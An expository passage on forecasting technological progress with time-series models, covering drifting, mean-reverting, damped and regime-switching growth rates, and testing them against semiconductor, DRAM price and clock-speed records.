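Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, compared a drifting-rate model with a mean-reverting version on five years of daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. Their central forecasts for the next 360 days were similar, but the drifting-rate model's range was so wide that it included a small chance of the index falling almost to zero. The mean-reverting version's range was more in line with the index's past movements. Scott judged the ranges by their plausibility on this one series and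 did not compare them with what happened next.

In the running example, with *ρ* = 0.9 and a known long-run average of 0.35, the 90% factor after 20 years falls from 10.7 to 3.6. A rate step of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the next year's growth, then 0.018, then 0.0162, and so on, with the total approaching 0.20. Each step therefore eventually has the same effect as a single permanent shock of 0.20 to the level. Because each year brings one new step, the variance eventually grows by 0.05 a year, with 0.04 from the rate steps and 0.01 from the ordinary shocks. This is five times as fast as with a known constant rate, but the growth is still proportional to the horizon rather than to its cube.

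But the forecaster rarely knows the long-run average growth rate. With 20 years of data from this model, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.04. An error in the long-run average affects every future year, so it brings back a term in the forecast variance that grows with the square of the horizon. This raises the 20-year factor from 3.6 to 5.2.

| Horizon | Constant rate, estimated | Drifting rate | Mean-reverting rate, average known | Mean-reverting rate, average estimated |
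|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 years | 2.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 40 years | 6.1 | 310 | 7.8 | 22 |

The table gives the 90% factor for each version of the running example, assuming volatility, step size and persistence are known. The models barely differ at five years, so a forecaster could not use a back-test of five-year forecasts to choose which one to trust at 20 or 40 years.

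Persistence is also hard to estimate from 20 yearly changes, because deviations take more than six years to halve. A forecaster who assumes mean reversion is therefore relying mostly on the belief that the technology has a normal rate of progress and that whatever caused that rate will still operate decades from now.

### Damped trends

Mean reversion leaves the central forecast unchanged if today's rate already equals the long-run average. A damped trend instead assumes that growth will fade towards zero, so it also changes the central forecast.

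In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) forecast the future level by adding to the current level today's trend multiplied by *φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*τ*, where *φ* is a damping number between 0 and 1. With *φ* = 0.9 and a growth rate of 0.35, the forecast after 20 years is a 16-fold improvement, compared with 1,100-fold without damping, and the forecast improvement never exceeds about 23-fold. Even with *φ* = 0.98, the 20-year forecast is only about 300-fold.

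Damping has a good record in general forecasting. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* in 1985 and tested it on 1,001 series. It was more accurate than extending a linear trend, especially at long lead times. In the 2009 paper they fitted it to 3,003 series from M3, a large forecasting competition. The fitting procedure determined whether to damp each trend. It damped 84% of them when they calculated the starting level and trend from the first five observations, and 70% when they used all the observations.

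For yearly data, even the choice of model depended on the starting values. The procedure picked a random walk with constant drift for 8% of the series with one set and 24% with the other. Series of that length evidently contain little information about how a trend behaves.

The competition results may not carry over to technology. The longest forecasts for yearly series were six years ahead, and most of the 3,003 series did not measure the progress of a single technology over decades. Farmer and Lafond's back-test offers some support for mild damping, since progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast. But strong damping would have failed badly for a technology like memory chips, whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year over a 37-year record.

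Damping may also represent trends that end abruptly. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) describes a model in which the current trend continues each period with probability *φ* and otherwise ends. With yearly data and *φ* = 0.9, a trend would last ten years on average. The central forecast then levels off smoothly because the trend is more likely to have ended the further ahead we forecast, even if no individual technology slows down smoothly.

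### Why the estimated step size is often zero

The step size greatly affects a long forecast, but it is very hard to estimate from a short record. In the running example, the growth rate wanders by about 0.09 over 20 years, while the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10 every year, so most of the year-to-year variation a forecaster sees comes from the shocks.

The usual way to estimate such a number is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. When the true step size is small, many values fit almost equally well, and the best fit is often zero by chance. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, notes for a statistics program, adds that the best fit can even be a negative variance, which is impossible. The estimate is then set to zero, and the drifting-rate model becomes a constant-rate model.

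Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often maximum likelihood estimates the step size as exactly zero. The answer depends on *λ*, the length of the record multiplied by the ratio of step size to volatility. In the running example, *λ* is 20 × 0.02/0.10, or 4. At that value, the estimate is zero 72% of the time if the method also estimates the starting growth rate, and 40% of the time if it averages over possible starting rates instead. These percentages are for long records, so they are only approximate for 20 yearly changes.

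Statistical tests do little better. At *λ* = 4, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate detect the drift only about 25% of the time, so finding no significant change in the growth rate is very weak evidence that it is constant.

If a forecaster estimates the step size as zero when the growth rate drifts in steps of 0.02, the constant-rate model's 90% range will contain the outcome after 20 years only about half the time. The forecaster would see no sign of the error in the fitted model, because a step size of zero looks like an ordinary result.

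### Median-unbiased estimation

Stock and Watson's remedy starts with a test for changes in the growth rate. One version splits the record at each possible date, compares average growth before and after the split, and keeps the largest value of the test statistic. The more the rate drifts, the larger this value tends to be. Stock and Watson simulated many records for each value of *λ* and found the median statistic for each. To estimate *λ* for a real record, a forecaster calculates the statistic for that record and picks the *λ* whose median matches it.

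The test statistic has a median of 3.2 when the rate is constant, 3.6 when *λ* is 2 and 4.8 when *λ* is 4. In the running example, a statistic of 4.8 would give an estimated step size of 4 × 0.10/20, or 0.02, and a statistic of 3.6 would give 0.01. Such a small difference between statistics could easily be due to chance, but it changes the 20-year factor from 10.7 to 4.7. Tom Doan also warns in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)* that the published medians contain considerable simulation error. He supplies a table based on more simulations.

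The method's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, which removes the tendency to underestimate drift. But it adds no information, and at *λ* = 4 it still estimates zero drift about 29% of the time. By Stock and Watson's measure, which is based on how often an estimate falls within 50% of the true value, it is only about as accurate as the better of the two maximum likelihood methods, and its estimates are more often far too high.

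Their application to American economic growth shows how much uncertainty can remain even with a long record. They used quarterly output per person from 1947 to 1995, almost 200 observations. One form of maximum likelihood gave a step size of zero and a constant growth rate of 1.8% a year. Their largest median-unbiased estimate of the step size was 0.13 percentage points per quarter, which implies that trend growth fell from about 2.3% in the 1950s to 1.4% in the early 1990s. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate ran from zero to 0.62.

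Over 20 years, those values imply very different amounts of uncertainty. Growth of 1.8% a year would raise output per person by about 43%. With a step size of 0.13, future changes in the growth rate alone would produce a 90% range extending a factor of 1.24 above and below that forecast. With 0.62, the factor would be 2.8, so output per person could halve or quadruple. The data did not rule out a step size of 0.62, though few economists would consider the resulting range reasonable.

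### How a prior can decide the range

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability distribution for the step size, called a prior, and updates it using the data. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a single value, and an estimate of zero no longer removes drift from the forecast completely. But when the data contain little information about the step size, the updated distribution stays close to the prior.

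The table shows how far the growth rate might move in the running example, given the step size. The step size is treated as known, and a Kalman filter estimates today's rate.

| Step size | Typical change in rate over 20 years | 90% factor | 90% range after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 390-fold to 3,100-fold |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 330-fold to 3,600-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.7 | 230-fold to 5,100-fold |
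| 0.02 | 0.09 | 10.7 | 100-fold to 12,000-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 25 | 44-fold to 27,000-fold |

Suppose one forecaster considers step sizes of 0, 0.005 and 0.01 equally likely, and another considers 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 equally likely. Both have the same 20 yearly changes, which fit all five values about equally well. After averaging over the possible step sizes, the first forecaster's 90% factor is 3.6, and the second, more cautious forecaster's is about 12. They agree about the model, the data and the median forecast, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

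Chudý and colleagues point out that Bayesian ranges reach their stated coverage only on average over the prior. If the true step size is 0.02, the confident forecaster's 90% range contains the outcome only about 60% of the time. Müller and Watson widen their Bayesian ranges to protect against this.

Forecasters may also use a prior they haven't thought about, because software often supplies one. For example, the program that Quantargo documents uses a rule of thumb to build a default prior for the starting slope from the data. A default that works well for next month's sales could be a poor choice for forecasting technology over decades. A useful check before relying on such a forecast is to work out what the chosen values imply for the growth rate in 20 years. Someone who is 90% sure that the rate will stay within 0.05 of today's rate needs a step size of about 0.007, not 0.02.

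### What technology data suggest about the step size

A forecaster could also learn about the step size from other technologies. Each record is too short on its own, but dozens together may show how much growth rates typically drift relative to volatility. Farmer and Lafond pooled technologies to estimate their autocorrelation number, *θ*, but did not fit a drifting-rate model. Studies that fit one to technology costs seem to be rare.

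Their formulas still allow a rough estimate of the step size. If drifting rates account for the gap between *θ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.63 in the errors at 20 years, the step size is about a tenth of the volatility, or 0.01 in the running example. But drift builds up over decades, and the same amount would explain less than a third of the corresponding gap at five years, so something else must have contributed to the errors.

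The test with different estimation windows also suggests that a step size of 0.02 is too high for a typical technology with the example's volatility. With steps that large, the best window would be only about nine changes, and Farmer and Lafond's mean squared error at 20 years should have fallen only about threefold as the window grew from 4 changes to 16. The actual errors fell much more steeply, roughly as they would with a constant growth rate. However, only five of the 53 records were long enough for a 20-year forecast from a window of 16 changes, so this evidence is weak at the horizon where drift matters most.

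Pooling also requires an assumption about what technologies have in common. If they share the same ratio of step size to volatility, fast-improving technologies should have larger rate steps, because their costs are more volatile. A technology improving at 0.35 a year typically has a volatility of 0.24 to 0.29, so a ratio of one tenth implies a step size of 0.024 to 0.029. With 20 yearly changes to learn from, its 90% factor after 20 years would be about 40 to 90, compared with 12 to 20 if its growth rate were constant.

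## What changes when the growth rate jumps between regimes?

In a drifting-rate model, many small steps add up to a large change. The growth rate can also change suddenly, for example when a manufacturing method reaches its limit or a new source of funding appears. Regime-switching models describe such jumps.

### Hamilton's model

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models a series whose average growth rate occasionally shifts between a few values. The forecaster sees only the growth and has to infer when the shifts happened. Hamilton applied the model to American gross national product after the Second World War and found repeated shifts between positive and negative growth, which matched recessions well. Growth recovered after a typical recession, but output stayed permanently about 3% lower than it would otherwise have been.

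With two regimes, each year's growth is the rate for the current regime plus a shock:

*g*(*t*) = *μ*(fast) + *n*(*t*) in a fast year, or *μ*(slow) + *n*(*t*) in a slow year

A table gives the probability of switching from one regime to another each year. Suppose the technology in the running example grows at a rate of 0.40 in fast periods, which last 20 years on average, and 0.25 in slow periods, which last 10 years on average. The yearly chance of leaving a regime is one divided by its average length in years.

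| This year | Chance of fast growth next year | Chance of slow growth next year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (0.40) | 95% | 5% |
| Slow (0.25) | 10% | 90% |

In the long run, the technology spends two thirds of its time in the fast regime and one third in the slow one, so its average growth rate is 0.35, as before.

The chance of a switch depends only on the current regime, not on how long it has lasted. A fast period that began 30 years ago is no more likely to end this year than one that began last year. This assumption may be wrong for a technology approaching a physical limit.

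### Inferring the current regime

The forecaster updates the probability of each regime every year. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, a survey of these models, sets out the calculation. It starts with the long-run probabilities, if nothing better is available, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each regime's probability by how likely that regime was to produce the growth just observed, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
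2. Apply the switching table to get the probabilities for the next year.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a two-thirds chance of the fast regime, and growth in the first year is 0.25. With a volatility of 0.10, the fast regime is about a third as likely as the slow one to produce that result, so its probability falls to 39%. It falls to 20% after a second year at 0.25 and to 11% after a third. Growth of 0.325, halfway between the two rates, would have left the probabilities unchanged.

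In this model, the estimated growth rate always stays between 0.25 and 0.40, whereas the Kalman filter moves its estimate by the same share of any forecast error, however large. This limit makes the forecast resistant to one extraordinary year, but it also keeps the estimate from reaching 0.60 even if the true growth rate rises to that level.

### The range after 20 years

The difference between today's growth rate and the long-run average shrinks by 15% a year on average, because the chance of staying fast (0.95) exceeds the chance of switching from slow to fast (0.10) by 0.85. In this respect the model resembles the mean-reverting model, with a persistence of 0.85.

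If the forecaster knows only the long-run probabilities of the regimes, uncertainty about future regimes adds 0.87 to the variance of the 20-year forecast, and ordinary shocks add 0.20. The standard deviation is therefore 1.03. Under a normal approximation, the 90% interval extends a factor of about 5.5 above and below the central forecast, compared with 2.1 for a known constant rate. These figures assume that the two rates and the switching table are known.

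Knowing today's regime shifts the central forecast. If the first year still belongs to today's regime, a fast start raises the expected logarithm after 20 years from 7 to 7.32, and a slow start lowers it to 6.36. These values correspond to improvements of about 1,500-fold and 580-fold, which differ by a factor of 2.6. Most of this difference comes from the first ten years, because the starting regime has less effect on growth in later years.

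### Skewed and two-peaked forecasts

The normal approximation misses the distribution's skew toward slow growth. The technology has a 25% chance of staying in the fast regime for all 20 years, which is the best it can do apart from lucky shocks. Otherwise, it spends between one and 20 years in the slow regime. Combining these possibilities gives a median of about 1,300-fold and a 90% range from about 160-fold to 4,600-fold. The range extends a factor of 8 below the median but only 3.6 above it. The normal approximation, centred on 1,100-fold, gives a range of 200-fold to 6,000-fold.

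Reversing the lengths of the regimes would reverse the skew. If a technology usually grows slowly but has occasional bursts of fast growth, its forecast distribution has a long upper tail.

Hamilton's survey shows that the forecast for the next period is a weighted mixture of one bell curve per regime. Two bell curves of equal width combine into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the running example, the two growth rates are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the one-year forecast has one peak. The 20-year forecast also has one peak, because paths that switch between regimes end up between the extremes.

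The distribution of outcomes would have two peaks if regimes lasted much longer than the forecast period. Suppose the technology stays in one regime for all 20 years, with a two-thirds chance that it is the fast one. Outcomes then cluster around 3,000-fold for the fast regime and 150-fold for the slow one. The average of the logarithms still corresponds to 1,100-fold, but the outcome has only a 6% chance of falling within a factor of 1.5 of that. A planner would do better to prepare for the two cases separately.

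### One-way slowdowns

While an economy returns to something like its earlier growth after a recession, a technology that slows down may never speed up again. For example, rapid growth in processor clock speeds ended in the mid-2000s and has not resumed.

Whether a slowdown is permanent matters more as the horizon gets longer. Suppose a technology is growing at 0.40 and has a 5% chance each year of slowing to 0.25. If the slowdown is permanent, the central forecast after 20 years, based on the expected logarithm, is about 1,000-fold growth. If fast growth can return, as in the table above, it is 1,500-fold. After 40 years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6. If the record contains only the first fast period, both models fit it equally well, so the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether a successor technology is likely.

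In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann treat recurring regimes as a special case of a model in which every break can bring new parameter values. Assuming that regimes recur makes the estimates more precise if they do, because there are fewer parameters to estimate, but if they don't, the estimates stay wrong however much data the forecaster collects.

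### Finding past breaks

A forecaster has to find past breaks before learning from them. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, search all possible divisions of the record for the break dates that minimise the sum of squared differences between the data and the fitted model. For a simple growth rate, the fitted model is the average growth between consecutive breaks.

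Two breaks can divide a record of 20 yearly changes in 171 ways, and five breaks can divide it in 11,628. But every division is drawn from the same 210 stretches of consecutive years. Bai and Perron's algorithm uses this overlap to combine results for shorter stretches, so the amount of computation grows only with the square of the record's length, whatever the number of breaks.

Recent breaks matter most for a forecast, but they are the hardest to detect. If growth in the running example fell from 0.40 to 0.25 halfway through the record, average growth before and after the break would typically differ by 3.4 standard errors, compared with only 2.4 if the break came three years before the end. A search over every possible date will quite often find a gap of 2.4 standard errors by chance.

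Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that including data from before a break can improve a forecast, even when the break is clear, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. Suppose growth fell from 0.40 to 0.36 five years ago. The average of all 20 annual changes is biased upwards by 0.03, but its mean squared error is still 30% lower than that of the five-year average. If growth had fallen to 0.25 instead, the 20-year average would have a mean squared error more than six times that of the five-year average.

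### Forecasting the next break

Break detection finds past changes in the growth rate but doesn't predict future ones. A forecaster who finds the latest break and extends the current rate is assuming that no more breaks will happen, which is odd for a series that has already had several.

Pesaran and colleagues treat each regime's parameters as draws from a common distribution. They estimate that distribution's centre and spread from past regimes, and the frequency of breaks from how long those regimes lasted. They then simulate many possible futures. In each period, the current regime either continues or ends, and if it ends, the simulation draws new parameters from the common distribution. Averaging over the simulations gives a forecast distribution that allows for breaks at any date and of any plausible size.

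They tested this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills, using monthly data from 1947 to 1997 to forecast the following 60 months. The earlier data contained six breaks. The table compares the typical (root mean squared) errors, in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Latest regime, with new breaks possible | 1.36 |
| Latest regime, no new breaks | 1.58 |
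| Last five years of data | 2.00 |
| Older data given less weight | 2.04 |
| All data, no breaks | 2.06 |

Allowing for new breaks also improved coverage. The outcome fell outside the 90% range in 18% of months, compared with 35% when the forecast ruled out new breaks. Both figures should have been about 10%.

Although the test covers 60 months, it amounts to roughly one trial, because every forecast started from December 1997 and the whole advantage in coverage came from one break, the sharp fall in interest rates after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the forecast that allowed for new breaks never missed, while the one without them missed in 16 of 24 months. In the three years before, the forecast with new breaks did worse, missing in 11 of 36 months compared with 5 for the one without them.

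Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) ran a much larger comparison in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, testing several break models, including this one and drifting-parameter models, on 60 American economic series. In most series, a break model gave the most accurate central forecast, but its advantage was usually less than 5%. When they scored the whole forecast distribution, models without breaks did best in about 80% of the quarterly series and nearly all the monthly ones. Many of the best models used only a short window of recent data. Bauwens and colleagues think the width of the distributions explains much of the reversal.

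None of these forecasts went more than a year ahead. A new break is unlikely in that time, so allowing for one mostly makes the forecast less precise. A break is far more likely over 20 years, so these results provide little evidence about whether break models would help with forecasts that long.

### Can past regimes predict the next one?

The main objection to these models is that forecasters cannot tell what the next regime will be like from a record with only one or two regimes. Many technology records, including the one for AI training compute, contain only one or two clear changes in growth.

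A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a forecaster has seen two regimes, with growth rates of 0.40 and 0.25, and assumes only that the growth rates of regimes follow some bell curve. The standard formula for predicting a third draw from two observations gives a 90% range from −0.50 to 1.15, which means the technology could get 40% worse each year or more than triple. With seven regimes, as Pesaran and colleagues had, and the same spread, the range would be 0.10 to 0.55, which is wide but usable.

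A forecaster with few past regimes to learn from has to supply most of the information through a prior. Bauwens and colleagues warn that a vague prior can produce extreme forecasts when a break occurs. A forecaster can centre the distribution for the new regime on the latest regime instead of on the average of all past regimes, but they point out that this makes little difference when there have been few breaks, because the distribution is then too wide for its centre to matter much.

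More data may not settle the matter either. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, fitted Hamilton's model to revised figures for the same 131 quarters, which included several recessions. He again found Hamilton's estimates, with output shrinking by about 0.3% a quarter in one regime and growing by 1.1% in the other. But two other sets of estimates fitted the data better, and in those, output fell much more sharply in the bad regime, which usually lasted a single quarter. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, he no longer found Hamilton's estimates among the solutions.

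Parts of this criticism have good answers. Boldin found that a model with three regimes (recession, normal growth and rapid growth) was more stable, so the trouble lay partly in Hamilton's specification. Hamilton's later survey reports that a simpler two-regime model, fitted to output data alone, gave estimates close to those implied by the official recession dates. The simpler model's published recession probabilities have also tracked those dates well since 2005. But this is evidence that the model can recognise a familiar regime soon after it begins, not that it can forecast an unfamiliar one 15 years ahead.

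The more persuasive reply is that a constant-rate forecast also depends on an assumption about the next regime, namely that there won't be one. A forecaster who cannot estimate the next growth rate from past data can still try a few plausible values, based on what happened to other technologies, and show how the forecast changes with them.

### When no break has happened yet

If the record contains no breaks, a forecaster who uses the observed frequency will estimate the chance of a break as zero. But 20 years without a break are quite compatible with a yearly chance of 3% or 5%.

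A Bayesian calculation gives a better answer. Let *p* be the yearly chance that the current regime continues, and suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. This is the prior that Bauwens and colleagues used. The probability of *n* unbroken years is *p*^*n*, so after seeing them the forecaster gives more weight to high values of *p*. Averaging the chance of *m* more unbroken years over the updated distribution gives:

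chance of *m* more unbroken years = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 20 unbroken years, the chance of a break in the next year is 1/22, or 4.5%. The chance of 20 more unbroken years is 21/41, or 51%, and the chance of 40 more is 34%.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior. In their main estimates, Pesaran and colleagues used a different "non-informative" prior, which puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1. With that prior, the chance of 20 more unbroken years is 71%. Knowledge of the technology could change the estimate much more, in either direction.

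The calculation also doesn't specify how growth changes after a break. Suppose the first break would permanently halve the growth rate, and today's rate of 0.35 is known exactly. With the 51% prior, allowing for breaks lowers the median forecast after 20 years from 1,100-fold to about 630-fold. The 90% range without breaks is 530-fold to 2,300-fold. Including them changes it to about 30-fold to 2,000-fold, so the lower end falls by a factor of 16 while the upper end hardly moves. If breaks could also speed up growth, the upper end would rise too, so the forecaster's view of the first break's likely direction matters as much as its probability.

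## How would the methods have done on semiconductors?

Semiconductors are a useful test of the forecasting methods because they have unusually long records of fast improvement, with several clear changes in the growth rate. But people use "Moore's law" for at least six different trends, which slowed at different times and by different amounts.

### Six measures of progress

In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, a growth rate of 0.69. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, or 0.35, as *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* recounts. Chipmakers fit in more transistors mainly by moving to a new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node. Each node makes the smallest features about 30% smaller, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same area. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2019),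 new nodes arrived every three years until the mid-1990s, then every two years until 2014. Intel then took about five years to reach the next one.

The cost per transistor depends on this density and on the cost of processing a given area of silicon. According to figures Intel gave its investors, the cost per transistor fell ninefold between 2002 and 2014, a growth rate of −0.18. From about 2012, several companies that pay others to make their chips complained that their cost per transistor had stopped falling.

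Farmer and Lafond measured much faster declines over longer periods. Their growth rates are −0.50 for transistors, −0.45 for DRAM (the main memory chips in computers) and −0.58 for hard disks, with volatilities of 0.24, 0.38 and 0.32. Applying their transistor figures to Intel's costs from 2002 would have given a median forecast of a 400-fold fall by 2014, with a 90% range of about 80-fold to 2,000-fold. Costs actually fell ninefold, far outside that range. The two records measure different things, so this is not a fair test of the constant-rate model, but it shows the danger of applying a growth rate from one measure to another.

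Memory prices have fallen especially unevenly. Flamm's index of DRAM prices fell by about 45% a year between 1974 and 1985, but much more slowly over the next ten years, when trade disputes affected the market. It fell rapidly again in the late 1990s. A Korean export price index, which continues the record, barely changed between the end of 2011 and the end of 2016. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* also found that prices fell by an average of 36% a year over 1957–2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010.

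Memory prices rose sharply in 2026. The blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (Battle Penguin, 2026) reports that the price of one memory kit went from $2.69 per gigabyte in September 2025 to $11.56 in March 2026. Only three large companies make DRAM, so small changes in supply or demand can move the price a lot.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose from about 1 megahertz in 1980 to 750 megahertz in 2000, but stalled around 2004. Processor performance on a single task kept improving, though more slowly. Flamm found that performance on standard tests of non-numerical software improved by 58% a year in 1995–2000, about 33% in 2000–2004 and 17% in 2005–2016.

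Computation per dollar has the longest record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. His earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), put the improvement at perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A forecaster in 1940 who extended the old trend would have expected computing to become about 1.6 times better in 20 years, whereas the later average rate implies an improvement of about 6,400 times.

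The table converts these figures into growth rates.

| Measure | Period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area, if each node doubles them | 1970s to mid-1990s | 0.23 |
| | Mid-1990s to 2014 | 0.35 |
| | 2014 to 2019, Intel | 0.14 |
| Intel's cost per transistor | 2002–2014 | −0.18 |
| DRAM price | 1974–1985 | −0.59 |
| | 1985–1995 | −0.24 |
| | 1995–1999 | −0.62 |
| | 1999–2011 | −0.42 |
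| | 2011–2016 | 0.02 |
| Clock speed | 1980–2000 | 0.33 |
| | After 2004 | About 0 |
| Speed on a single task | 1995–2000 | 0.46 |
| | 2000–2004 | 0.29 |
| | 2005–2016 | 0.16 |
| Computation per dollar | Century before the Second World War | 0.02 |
| | 1940–2001 | 0.44 |

Economists disagree about when the decline in computing costs slowed. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s but only 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. Flamm's estimates also show a marked slowdown. Another study found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices kept falling as fast as before, but Flamm thinks this study left out important chip characteristics. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the decline in the cost of computation slowed only from the mid-2010s.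 Users may have avoided part of the slowdown in ordinary processors by moving their work to other hardware.

That other hardware includes graphics processors, which depend on the same manufacturing technology. Nvidia and AMD skipped a node because of its cost and waited from 2011 to 2016 to move to a new one. The price per gigabyte of the stacked memory in AI processors also rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the cost of an older type of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. These figures are uncertain because, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* notes, manufacturers sell stacked memory under confidential contracts. More expensive memory slows the growth of computation per dollar even if the rest of the processor keeps getting cheaper.

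### A forecast of memory prices from 2000

The DRAM record is long enough to test the methods by hand. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2000 wants to know the price of a gigabyte of memory in 10 and 20 years. The inputs are:

- **Starting price:** about $1,000 per gigabyte, with no adjustment for inflation.
- **Growth rate:** −0.46, the average fall in Flamm's index from 1974 to 1999.
- **Estimation window:** 26 yearly changes.
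- **Volatility:** 0.38, from Farmer and Lafond.
- **Step size in the drifting-rate model:** 0.038, a tenth of the volatility, which is roughly the ratio that Farmer and Lafond's pooled forecast errors suggest.

The last two inputs involve some hindsight. Intel first sold DRAM in 1970, so Farmer and Lafond's 37-year record must include years after 2000, and their pooled results appeared only in 2015.

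With a constant growth rate, the median forecast is $10 in 2010 and $0.10 in 2020. The error variance after 20 years is 0.38² × (20 + 20²/26), or 5.1, so the standard deviation is 2.26 and the 90% range extends a factor of 41 above and below the median. That range is $0.0025 to $4.20 for 2020 and about $1 to $100 for 2010.

The drifting-rate model gives almost the same median. If prices fell evenly within each of Flamm's periods, the Kalman filter estimates a rate of −0.45 for 2000, because the fast decline of the late 1990s offsets the slow one before it. But its ranges are wider, at about $0.50 to $210 for 2010 and $0.0003 to $35 for 2020.

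DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons* lists a price of about $30 in April 2010, and ksec's blog post *dram prices hit historic low* reports prices of around $3 from late 2019 until 2022. Both outcomes fell within both models' ranges, but prices were about 3 times the median forecast in 2010 and about 30 times in 2020. The constant-rate model gave only a 7% chance of a price of $3 or more.

The next table adds three dates. The results for 2011 and 2016 compare the Korean index with the trend in Flamm's index, so they do not depend on the $1,000 starting price. An outcome is inside the 90% range if its ratio to the median forecast is at most the 90% factor.

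| Date | Years ahead | Price relative to median forecast | 90% factor, constant rate | 90% factor, drifting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| End of 2011 | 12 | 1.6 | 14 | 35 |
| End of 2016 | 17 | 18 | 28 | 140 |
| About 2020 | 20 | 29 | 41 | 340 |
| March 2026 | 26 | 1,800 | 91 | 2,300 |

By March 2026, the price was far outside the constant-rate range but still just inside the drifting-rate range. The constant-rate forecast had failed before the price surge, since the September 2025 price was about 360 times the forecast's median.

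The drifting-rate model did worse than the constant-rate model at 20 years, when both ranges contained the outcome. Its interval score was 11.7, compared with 7.4 for the constant-rate model, and lower scores are better. At 26 years it did better, scoring 15 compared with 68. These are not separate trials, because every row follows the same technology from the same starting date.

The 20-year result is also close. If the starting price had been $700 instead of $1,000, a price of $3 would have been at the edge of the constant-rate range. The prices are not perfectly comparable either, because some are shop prices and others are market prices for chips.

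The result also depends on the starting date. Flamm's index fell at an average rate of 0.42 a year from early 1974 to early 1995. Extending that trend from 1995 gives a price at the end of 2016 that is too low by a factor of about 4, compared with 18 for the forecast from 2000. The later forecaster had more data but started just after several years of unusually rapid decline.

The step size matters even more. If it were a fifth of the volatility, as in the running example, the 90% factor after 20 years would be about 8,000. The range for 2020 would run from a thousandth of a cent to about $500, which is too wide to be very useful.

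A forecaster in 2000 would have had little evidence that the growth rate was changing. The average rate differed greatly between Flamm's five periods before 2000, but with a volatility of 0.38, a constant rate would produce differences that large about one time in five. Stronger evidence came only after 2011, when the 20-year forecast was more than half over. The average change over the five years of near-standstill that followed was 2.6 standard errors above the old trend, which is harder to explain by chance.

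### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

Memory prices were so volatile that even the constant-rate model gave wide ranges. Clock speed had risen much more steadily, so both models gave narrower ranges for it, and both failed badly.

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Making a transistor 30% shorter halved its area, allowed a clock speed about 40% higher and halved its power use. Because power fell in proportion to area, engineers could fit twice as many transistors into the same space and run them faster without producing more heat.

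In the mid-2000s, a transistor's power use stopped falling in proportion to its area, so chips with more transistors and higher clock speeds became too hot to cool cheaply. Intel and others stopped relying on higher clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only when software can divide its work between them. Heat remained a problem, and researchers projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip's processors might have to stay switched off at any time.

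Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had extrapolated clock speed from its growth since 1980. The growth rate was 0.33, and the changes over five-year periods imply a volatility of about 0.15. The table uses 20 yearly changes and, again, a step size of a tenth of the volatility.

| Year | Median forecast | 90% range, constant rate | 90% range, drifting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 GHz | 8 to 55 GHz | 6 to 70 GHz |
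| 2020 | 560 GHz | 110 to 2,800 GHz | 50 to 6,000 GHz |

Flamm reports that until shortly before 2019, Intel's fastest processor ran at 4 gigahertz. Both models missed at both horizons, because a growth rate that drifts in small steps rarely falls from 0.33 to zero in four years.

A model that allowed for a break could have included this outcome. With the equal-weight prior from the previous section, 20 years without a break still leave a 16% chance of a break in the next four years. If the forecaster had assumed that the first break would stop growth, 4 gigahertz would have been inside the 90% range for 2020. But 20 years of steadily rising clock speeds gave no evidence for that assumption, so the forecaster would have needed engineering knowledge about heat to support it.

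### What the industry roadmaps expected

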